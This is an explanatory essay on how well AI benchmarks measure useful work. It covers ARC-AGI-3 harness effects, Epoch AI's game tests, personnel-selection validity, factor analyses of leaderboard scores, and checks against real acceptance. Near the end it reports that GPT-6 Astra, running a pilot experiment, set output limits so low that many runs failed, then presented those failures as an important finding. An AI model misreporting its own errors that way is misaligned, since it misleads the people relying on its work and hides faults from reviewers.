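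The Foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The testers' prompt mentioned neither ARC nor this code, but the model still used the correct colours in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how many of its correct answers depended on that training.

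### How models came to solve ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and players learn in the early ones what they need for the later ones. The designers checked whether any two games were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

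The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. Thinking between moves does not count. The Foundation calls measuring efficiency only by moves an "opinionated decision". A model that practised thousands of similar games before the test is not penalised for it, although Chollet's definition is about how much experience a learner needs. The test therefore has to rely mainly on the novelty of its games to limit the advantage of such practice.

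When the benchmark came out, leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes. An alternative setup, called the provider adapter, also uses features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

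| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Fable 5.2 scores about 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup and slightly lower with the adapter. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

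OpenAI had described the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

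There is a case for each setup. Someone who wants to know how well a product learns should let it keep its recent reasoning, as it does in ordinary use. Someone comparing models from different companies has a reason to prefer identical conditions. ARC Prize now reports results for both. More broadly, a score reflects a whole system, as an entry in its 2026 competition illustrates. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics processor and no internet access, and attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices.

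Either way, the progress is large, and it includes progress in efficiency, which the test was meant to isolate. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. Although people can solve every game, any one person may not be able to solve them all, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

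ARC Prize does not conclude that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, an ARC Prize interviewee defines artificial general intelligence more loosely, as the point when nobody can find problems that people can do and AI cannot. Saturating one set of games removes one source of such problems. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

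### A game that nobody outside Epoch can name

ARC Prize tries to prevent practice by inventing new games, while Epoch AI has tried keeping the game secret. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) contains 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game and works much like Epoch's chess benchmark. A program plays random games to the middle and keeps positions with a single best next move. The model reads each position as text and submits a move, which a program compares with the answer. Epoch does not publish the prompt, sample positions or transcripts.

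By August 2026 models had improved at these puzzles, although Epoch AI thought it unlikely that developers had trained them on the game after their initial training on text. Epoch takes this as evidence that the reasoning that models learn from other tasks is already fairly flexible. If developers had improved models only at the tasks they trained them on, scores on a game the models hadn't practised should have stayed flat.

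The inference is weaker the more familiar the game is. A variant of a well-known game may share tactics with the original, and models' training data includes text about many games. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how similar the two games are. A model could be flexible enough to cope with an altered board game but not with an unfamiliar kind of contract.

Epoch AI chose another game, Earthborne Rangers, because the difficulty of learning it resembles that of learning an unfamiliar task at work. It is a fairly obscure card-based board game, and a session takes an experienced player two to four hours. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays ten sessions, keeps notes, and is scored on the better of the last two. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) treats improvement across sessions as a proxy for learning unfamiliar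 tasks, on the job or elsewhere. At first, models barely improved with practice. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten sessions than with two.

A game can also have shortcuts that spoil the measurement. GPT-6 Astra's score jumped when the model found a card that let it bypass much of the planning Epoch wanted to test. The rules allowed the card, and the best human player had used it too, but Epoch banned it from later tests because a high score would otherwise have depended on finding one trick. Epoch could change the rules because nobody needs the game to stay as it is. The builder of a work benchmark has less freedom, since banning a legitimate shortcut would make the task less like the job.

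### Would anyone hire an accountant this way?

One objection is that absurd questions are a poor way to judge job applicants. An employer who asked an applicant for an accounting job to draw a pelican on a bicycle would learn little about their accounting, so it seems odd to judge AI models this way.

Employers do, however, use tests that look nothing like the job, such as general ability tests, which may ask applicants to continue a series of numbers or rotate a shape. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarised 85 years of research on how well various methods predict job performance. They put the correlation at 0.51 for general ability tests and 0.54 for work samples, with the second figure taken from Hunter and Hunter (1984). Using both gave a correlation of 0.63, so each captured something the other missed.

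Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later lowered these estimates to 0.31 for general ability tests and 0.33 for work samples in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Researchers can usually measure job performance only for people who got the job. If an employer hired only applicants with high test scores, those scores vary little, and their correlation with performance is lower than it would be among all applicants. Analysts correct for this by raising the correlation. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had often raised it too much, especially in studies that tested existing employees whom the employer had not selected with the test.

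The two methods therefore still predict performance about equally well, but not very well. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. Structured interviews predicted best, with a correlation of 0.42, which gives the objection some support. In these interviews, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and interviewers score the answers by a fixed standard.

The research shows that a test doesn't have to resemble the job, but it doesn't show that a single odd question is a good test. Ability tests have many questions and fixed scoring rules, and psychologists have compared their scores with the performance of thousands of workers. The pelican test has one question and one judge. Its main fault as an interview is arguably that it is so short. Castillo's 48 prompts are no less absurd than Willison's one, but they would make a better test because there are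 more of them.

Even a test of exactly the right skill can rank people wrongly if it has too few questions. When Epoch gave five chess players 20 puzzles each, a player rated 2265 solved 50%, while one rated 2035 solved 75%. Since 20 puzzles were too few to rank strong chess players correctly, one drawing is unlikely to show which strong models are better at office work.

An interview also has a different purpose, because an employer has to choose one applicant for a particular job and needs to know how that person will do in it. Someone following AI may only want to know whether this year's models are generally better than last year's, and a crude test can show this if the improvement is large.

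### Why models may not follow the human pattern

The hiring research can't establish that puzzles with no use at work are valid tests for AI, because its correlations come from people. An applicant who does well on puzzles with unfamiliar shapes has usually had little practice with them, so the score probably reflects an ability that also helps at work. A model may have trained on millions of similar shapes, and its score may reflect that practice instead. Testers can't easily check, because developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail.

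The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models do well where training gave them enough knowledge of a field and exact feedback on correct answers, while human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field in this way. The contrast is probably too sharp, since people also reason better about subjects they know. But if it is even partly right, solving a checkable puzzle is weaker evidence that a model will cope with a badly organised set of accounts than that a person will.

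A large gain on a puzzle benchmark can come with mixed results elsewhere, and GPT-6 Astra is a possible example. On ARC Prize's puzzles, in the standard setup, it scored 62.7%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis gave both models a score of 61 on its broad Intelligence Index. Astra's rating for long knowledge-work tasks rose by about 80 Elo points, but its rating on an economically weighted benchmark fell by roughly as much. We would expect a person who improved that much on an ability test to improve more consistently at work. One pair of models can't settle whether puzzle benchmarks track progress at work.

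The hiring studies also had much more evidence, since they covered many thousands of mostly unconnected workers. A typical AI leaderboard has a few dozen models, and many are successive versions from the same company or share training methods and data. Ten related models provide much less evidence about a correlation than ten unrelated people, and a new training method could change the correlation across all the models within months.

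Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Models may have a general capability, somewhat like the one that IQ tests measure in people. Or companies may work separately on each field, buying training data for coding, law and mathematics, and make sure that every release improves on all of them. If the second explanation is right, a puzzle would track progress at work only for as long as companies kept improving both puzzle-solving and work skills, and a company that decided to concentrate on coding could end the correlation with its next model.

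If gains come only from separate efforts on individual tasks, scores should not rise on a task that no company has worked on. Epoch's undisclosed game is such a task, and the improvement on it is evidence of at least some general capability. A task with no commercial value is better for this test than a valuable one, because a rise on the valuable task could be due only to training data that somebody had paid for.

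## What correlations among benchmarks show

A puzzle can stand in for useful work only if models that do better on the puzzle also tend to do better at the work. Models that rank high on one benchmark do usually rank high on others, even across categories such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order the models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

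The correlation among benchmark scores might mean that a single ability accounts for all of them. It could also arise because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, or because companies train their models for many kinds of test at once.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

The main tool for studying this is factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores. In outline, a researcher

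1. makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark;
2. rescales each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with different units count equally;
3. calculates the correlation between every pair of columns;
4. looks for an unobserved quantity, called a factor, that could produce those correlations, and estimates how strongly each benchmark depends on it (the benchmark's loading);
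5. adds another factor if the correlations left over are too large to be chance.

Suppose chess puzzles correlate at 0.72 with coding and at 0.63 with writing quotations, and coding correlates at 0.56 with quotations. If a single factor explains these correlations, each one equals the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Loadings of 0.9 for chess, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for quotations fit these figures: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, here 81% for chess and 49% for quotations. In this invented example, the chess puzzles are the best single measure of the factor, even though solving them isn't economically useful work.

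The perfect fit is not evidence of a single factor, because a researcher can usually find three loadings that reproduce the three positive correlations among three benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so a single factor could easily fail to fit them.

A general factor is a single factor that accounts for much of the variation that many tests share. Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904 to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the general factor, which is a pattern in scores, from the claim that a single capacity causes the pattern. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern can exist without such a capacity. If each test draws on many small skills, and any two tests share some of them, all the scores will correlate.

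### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, but developers stop using old benchmarks once models saturate them, so a model from 2021 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

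σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) traces an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 2, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

Two models can be compared even if one was tested only on old benchmarks and the other only on new ones, as long as enough other models were tested on both. Those other models' scores show how much harder the new benchmarks are. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the values of C, D and α that came closest to reproducing those scores.

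Only differences between values on the index are meaningful, so its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and treats a ten-point rise as equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. The index is therefore safer for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another.

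One index combines many benchmarks, including some with little connection to paid work, into a single number per model. That number predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The research group METR estimates how long people need for the longest software tasks that a model can usually complete. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

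But the formula assumes one capability per model, so the index can't be evidence that only one exists. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) estimates a separate index for each field, using only that field's benchmarks and keeping the difficulty of each benchmark fixed. Claude models, for example, have consistently done better in software engineering than their general index would suggest, and worse in mathematics, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A buyer choosing a coding model by the general index alone would have underrated Claude.

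### Is there a second dimension, and is it work?

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for such departures across the index's data. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible, then the best sum for what remains, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, a related method, it includes variation specific to individual benchmarks as well as the variation they share, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

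The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. Balrog, which tests models on games, had a weight of 0.27, slightly more than the 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs. At least in these data, a set of games followed the general trend about as closely as a set of paid tasks.

The second component was barely stronger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they did well at long tasks with tools but comparatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. A simulated office called The Agent Company had the largest weight, at 0.42, but the Factorio Learning Environment, based on a game about building factories, had a weight of 0.33 in the same direction. So the component does not separate paid work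 from everything else. The game and the office both require the model to take many actions in sequence.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rates each model on four capabilities. Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI define one, science questions another, long tasks such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index a third, and older question-answering tests the fourth. The four ratings predicted held-out scores better than a single index did, which is some reason to doubt that scores on abstract puzzles are a good guide to performance on freelance work.

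But the evidence for these particular four axes is thin. Only 6% of the table's cells contained scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each release in a model family probably improves on the one before. The analysis also includes people as test-takers. Most people find the puzzles easy and the science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. This contrast probably helps separate the axes, which might be less distinct if the analysis included only models.

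### How a shared trend inflates correlation

Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's measurements, which run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Opus 4.5 would beat GPT-2 XL on almost any test, so including both models raises the correlation between two tests without showing that the tests measure the same thing.

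A partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models with the same release date. If r_xy is the correlation between tests x and y, and r_xt and r_yt are their correlations with release date, the partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with release date. The date trend alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The partial correlation, controlling for release date, is (0.8 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.31/0.51, or about 0.61. Scores on the two tests therefore still correlate among models of the same age, but less strongly than 0.8 suggests. If the tests had correlated at 0.49, the partial correlation would have been zero.

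The difference matters most to a buyer choosing between current models, because a trend over time can't help rank two models released on the same day. If scores follow bell curves, the two tests in the example would rank about 20% of pairs drawn from the whole period in opposite orders, but about 29% of pairs released on the same day. The pelican test's failure in April 2026 involved two models released on the same day.

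Removing the trend would be a mistake for someone who wants to know how far AI has come since 2023, because newer models really are better and that improvement is what they want to measure.

Benchmark rankings of recent models still agree to some extent. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) examined 44 recent systems in Epoch AI's public table. Predictions based on scores on other benchmarks correctly ordered 83% of pairs of systems, compared with 50% for guessing, and were more accurate than predictions based on release date. The paper also found signs of more specific strengths. Adding a language model's estimate of a system's benchmark score to a prediction based on two general factors cut the squared error by 42%, so the two factors evidently miss a good deal of what can be known about a system.

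The general factor may have weakened. In Krakauer's data on four benchmarks (two of mathematics, one of coding and one of general knowledge), the first principal component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models specialised for reasoning. But the earlier group had eight models and the later one four, so a single unusual model could have produced much of the change.

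### Separating size from ability

Model size has much the same effect as release date, because models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tend to do better on most tests. Ryan Kearns tried to separate size from ability in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks that few employers would pay for, such as recognising sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them.

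The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains part of the agreement, but a moderate correlation remains. The 0.48 may understate what the tasks have in common. If larger models have more of some common ability, removing the effect of size also removes some of the correlation that ability produces.

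An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variation, and larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that this general factor is mostly a proxy for model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities determine the scores, with some measurement error. When Kearns fitted this model, no single factor dominated, and the two largest had similar shares, 41% and 36%.

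Adding size to the model did not cause this change, so it is weaker evidence against a general factor than it looks. Kearns had also transformed the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve, and this transformation stretches out differences near the bottom and top of each scale. A model with the transformed scores and no information about size gave almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. The new model predicted left-out tasks with a lower average error than principal components did, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.64). The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is the more dependable finding.

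### Do work benchmarks form a factor of their own?

If work benchmarks measured an ability that exams and puzzles miss, their scores should correlate with one another more than the general factor can explain. Zhu tested this on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but the main results come from only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

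Zhu classed four of the twelve benchmarks as economic: GDPval (the version with Elo ratings); Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of command-line tasks; and two tests from the τ-Bench family, in which an agent must follow a company's policies while dealing with a simulated customer. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

According to the file records, Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds about an hour before capturing the data. One hypothesis had two parts, so the table has five rows.

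| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variation | Met: 74.5% |
| That factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and more than of any other factor | Met: 50.5% |
| Removing the date trend shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | Narrowly missed: 14.9 points |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | All four load mainly on one factor that passes a test against random data | Not met |
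| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The 95% interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Met with linear methods |

Squaring the loadings and adding them up for each of the three factors gives 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The 74.5% figure is the largest sum's share of the total. That share depends on the method, rising to 90.2% with one row per model and to 94.5% with ranks in place of scores, but one factor dominates in every version.

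Zhu removed the date trend by predicting each score from release date with a straight line, then analysed what was left. The dominant factor's share fell to 59.6%. The result missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, but this means little because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per model, the drop was 24.1 points. There are too few data to tell how much of the factor's dominance comes from the date trend.

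The result on a separate economic factor is clearer. Zhu found only one factor stronger than random tables of the same size would produce, both before and after removing the date trend. In the original scores, the second factor's strength was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. With only 96 rows, though, a second factor had to be fairly strong to pass, so the test could have missed a modest ability specific to work.

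When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with GDPval at 0.84. So did a harder version of Terminal-Bench that Zhu had classed as scientific coding, at 0.82, and a test of broad factual knowledge, at 0.69. It would be a stretch to call that factor "economic usefulness" when a factual knowledge test loads on it nearly as heavily as GDPval does.

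### Predicting the economic scores

Zhu also tested whether a benchmark's scores can be predicted from the rest of the leaderboard. Zhu picked one economic benchmark, summarised the other eleven, and used four fifths of the models to learn how that summary relates to scores on the chosen benchmark. Zhu then predicted the hidden scores of the remaining fifth, and repeated the process until every model had a prediction for every economic benchmark.

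A model's release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in economic scores. A simple average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The typical error was 0.474 of the models' standard deviation with the average and 0.433 with the three factors. Squared error was therefore about 0.037 lower with the three factors, which matches the gain Zhu reports (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

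The gain is real under these conditions but small. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by a slightly larger 0.048 on average. So the leaderboard seems to contain more than one dimension, but the extra information isn't specific to the economic benchmarks.

The gain also depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which combines the inputs in a weighted sum and discourages large weights. Another linear method gave nearly the same gain. But with two tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups, using three factors in place of the average raised squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result is more credible, because the tree-based methods were already less accurate than ridge regression and 96 cases may be too few for them to use three inputs well. But Zhu did not specify in the plan which method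 would decide the question, so the final hypothesis has weaker support than a simple "met" suggests.

Zhu's study doesn't report how well exams and puzzles alone predict work benchmarks, which would be the most useful figure for the dispute about non-work prompts. When Zhu hid GDPval, the three other economic benchmarks stayed among the eleven predictors. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a sharper test. The closest available evidence is that the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, with an average of 0.79 across all pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that academic tests are weak predictors of performance on work benchmarks.

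Predictions that are accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular model. Zhu explained 88% of the variation in GDPval ratings with three factors. Yet Grok 4.3 without reasoning did more than a standard deviation better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that did notably worse. A firm deciding whether to use one of these models for office documents would have learned something from GDPval that it could not have learned from the rest of the leaderboard.

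These correlations involve no external criterion, such as whether a client would accept the work, so a successful prediction shows only that one set of tests agrees with another.

### A cheap imitation of professional work

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks that resemble an occupation's work predict GDPval scores better than general benchmarks do. Its suite, EconEvals, includes tests for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with questions written by a language model.

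For each O\*NET task, the pipeline first creates a fictional worker with an employer, a job title and years of experience. GPT-5-mini plays this worker, and an interviewer asks for a prompt that cut the time needed for the task by 90% to 100%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, checks whether someone in the occupation would really do this and whether the prompt contains everything needed for an answer. If the prompt fails, the interviewer asks for one that saved a little less time, and so on. Asking for large savings first encourages prompts that cover most of the task. Simpler instructions had mostly produced rewordings of the O\*NET description.

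Each occupation has at least 50 prompts. Wan and colleagues estimate that the whole set cost less than $1,000 and that GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000, although they have only low to medium confidence in the second figure. They also say GDPval's tasks are better because they require finished work and test tool use.

Ten models answered the prompts, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. Within each occupation, the models' ranking correlated with their GDPval ranking at 0.67 on average. The invented tests predicted GDPval as well as or better than general capability benchmarks did in most cases, but Wan and colleagues report that only seven out of nine were statistically significant.

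Ten models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. For a single occupation, an observed correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than 43 independent samples would, because the same ten models appear every time. On the other hand, GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, so its scores are noisy, and noise in either test lowers the observed correlation. The study gives some evidence that resemblance to the job improves prediction, but it can't show by how much.

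Using the same judge can also make different tests rank models similarly. Wan and colleagues built another 143 tests from real user prompts, each covering one work activity, and the models ranked in a similar order on most of them. One model had a statistically clear lead in 37 of these tests, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It may have been better at all these activities. But the same kind of judge scored every test, so a style of answer that the judge scores highly would raise a model's results on all of them and look like a general factor.

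Tests of instructing or advising people separated the ten models most, while tests of most record-keeping activities hardly separated them. Firms pay for record-keeping, but a test of it would have been nearly useless for comparing these models.

### One ability, or training in many fields?

Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, gives two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together: models have a common ability, or they are trained separately in each field. Burnham calls a world where the first is true "deep" and one where the second is true "contingent". An ordinary leaderboard would look similar in either case.

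AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of text from the web and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once.

If a common ability drives scores across benchmarks, a prompt unrelated to work can measure that ability as well as a paid task can, or better if the prompt is harder to train for. Scores on it should also continue to correlate with performance at work when companies change their priorities.

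If benchmark gains come from separate training for each kind of task, scores on a puzzle that companies ignore would stay flat while models got much better at accounting, and the puzzle would understate progress. Separate training would also limit what work benchmarks show. A high score on legal briefs would be no evidence about engineering drawings, because a developer could have paid for training data in law but not in engineering. Only tests of a particular kind of work could then support a claim about that work, and a benchmark covering a few occupations would be a poor guide to the rest.

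Thomson's account of overlapping skills falls between the two. A puzzle and an accounting task might both require a model to keep track of several conditions, in which case training on one would help somewhat with the other. How well results on a prompt predicted performance at work would depend on which skills the prompt and the work shared.

The evidence so far fits a mixture. Claude's strength in software and relative weakness in mathematics suggest that a company's priorities affect what its models are good at. Burnham took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thought developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence. Epoch AI has also reported evidence of transfer. Models improved on its undisclosed game, and they rebuilt large software packages nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones, although they had presumably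 seen far less code in the rare ones. But the second result only shows transfer within coding, which may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

Burnham suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor, though outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the well-known unusual benchmarks a biased sample. A fairer test would choose the tasks before anyone had run a model on them and compare models released within a few months of one another, so that a shared trend over time could not produce the correlation.

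## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work

Even a well-chosen set of unusual tests would only show how tests relate to one another. A puzzle benchmark and a work benchmark could rank every model in the same order even if clients kept sending the models' work back. Researchers need to check scores against an external criterion to find out whether they predict performance at work.

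### What to check scores against

Researchers could measure at least four outcomes: whether the person who asked for the work accepts it, how much time the model saves, how many errors it prevents, and how much of the output people buy. For the medical equipment quotation, the buyer might order without asking for corrections, the sales representative might finish an hour earlier, fewer orders might come back because of wrong prices, or the supplier might sell more equipment.

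All four outcomes also depend on things other than the model. Acceptance depends on how strict the buyer is. The time saved depends on whether the supplier lets the model open the price list and how long someone spends checking the result. A supplier that checks every figure will send out few errors whichever model it uses, and a supplier that checks nothing may not discover its errors for months. Sales depend on prices and demand. A test may therefore fail to predict one of these outcomes because the outcome is a poor measure of performance, as Smith suspected of the sewing machine operators' earnings.

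Noise in the outcome also limits how high a correlation can be. If only half the variation in clients' decisions would recur when they judged the same work again, even a perfect measure of the work's quality would correlate with their decisions at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging clients' decisions over many pieces of work reduces this noise.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

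The most direct comparison of scores on a work benchmark with whether people accept the work involves SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real problems from open-source software projects. A program scores each solution by running tests on it. In the projects themselves, maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the code.

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those. To adjust for noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

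On average, the models passed the automated tests in about 56% of attempts. Their adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower, so the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the original problem.

The automated score also hid differences between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was much worse by the maintainers' standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63, and its main improvement over Opus 4 was in code quality, which the tests didn't measure.

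This is good evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how often a maintainer would merge a model's first attempt. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do in practice, because they could not revise their code after a review, as human developers usually do. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers were also judging solutions to old problems without their usual automatic checks, and their decisions did not affect the projects.

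Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that also works. METR had maintainers review a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, and the maintainers found a valid solution for only one of 27 problems, so in these projects the tests were mostly too lenient.

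A benchmark that overstates acceptance could still measure progress accurately if the gap stayed constant, as the "messiness tax" conjecture holds. In METR's data, adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is growing.

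### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. When its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February 2026, AI agents failed all three tasks, though he forecast that AI would be able to do such tasks by the end of the decade. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger attempt.

Six models worked on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

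Each task had a rubric based on what Epoch expects from its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

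Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. When asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The leading models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

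A usable draft with a few faults can still save time, but someone has to find the faults. The fault in the pilot experiment reversed the meaning of the result, and a reader who checked only the prose and the charts would not have found it.

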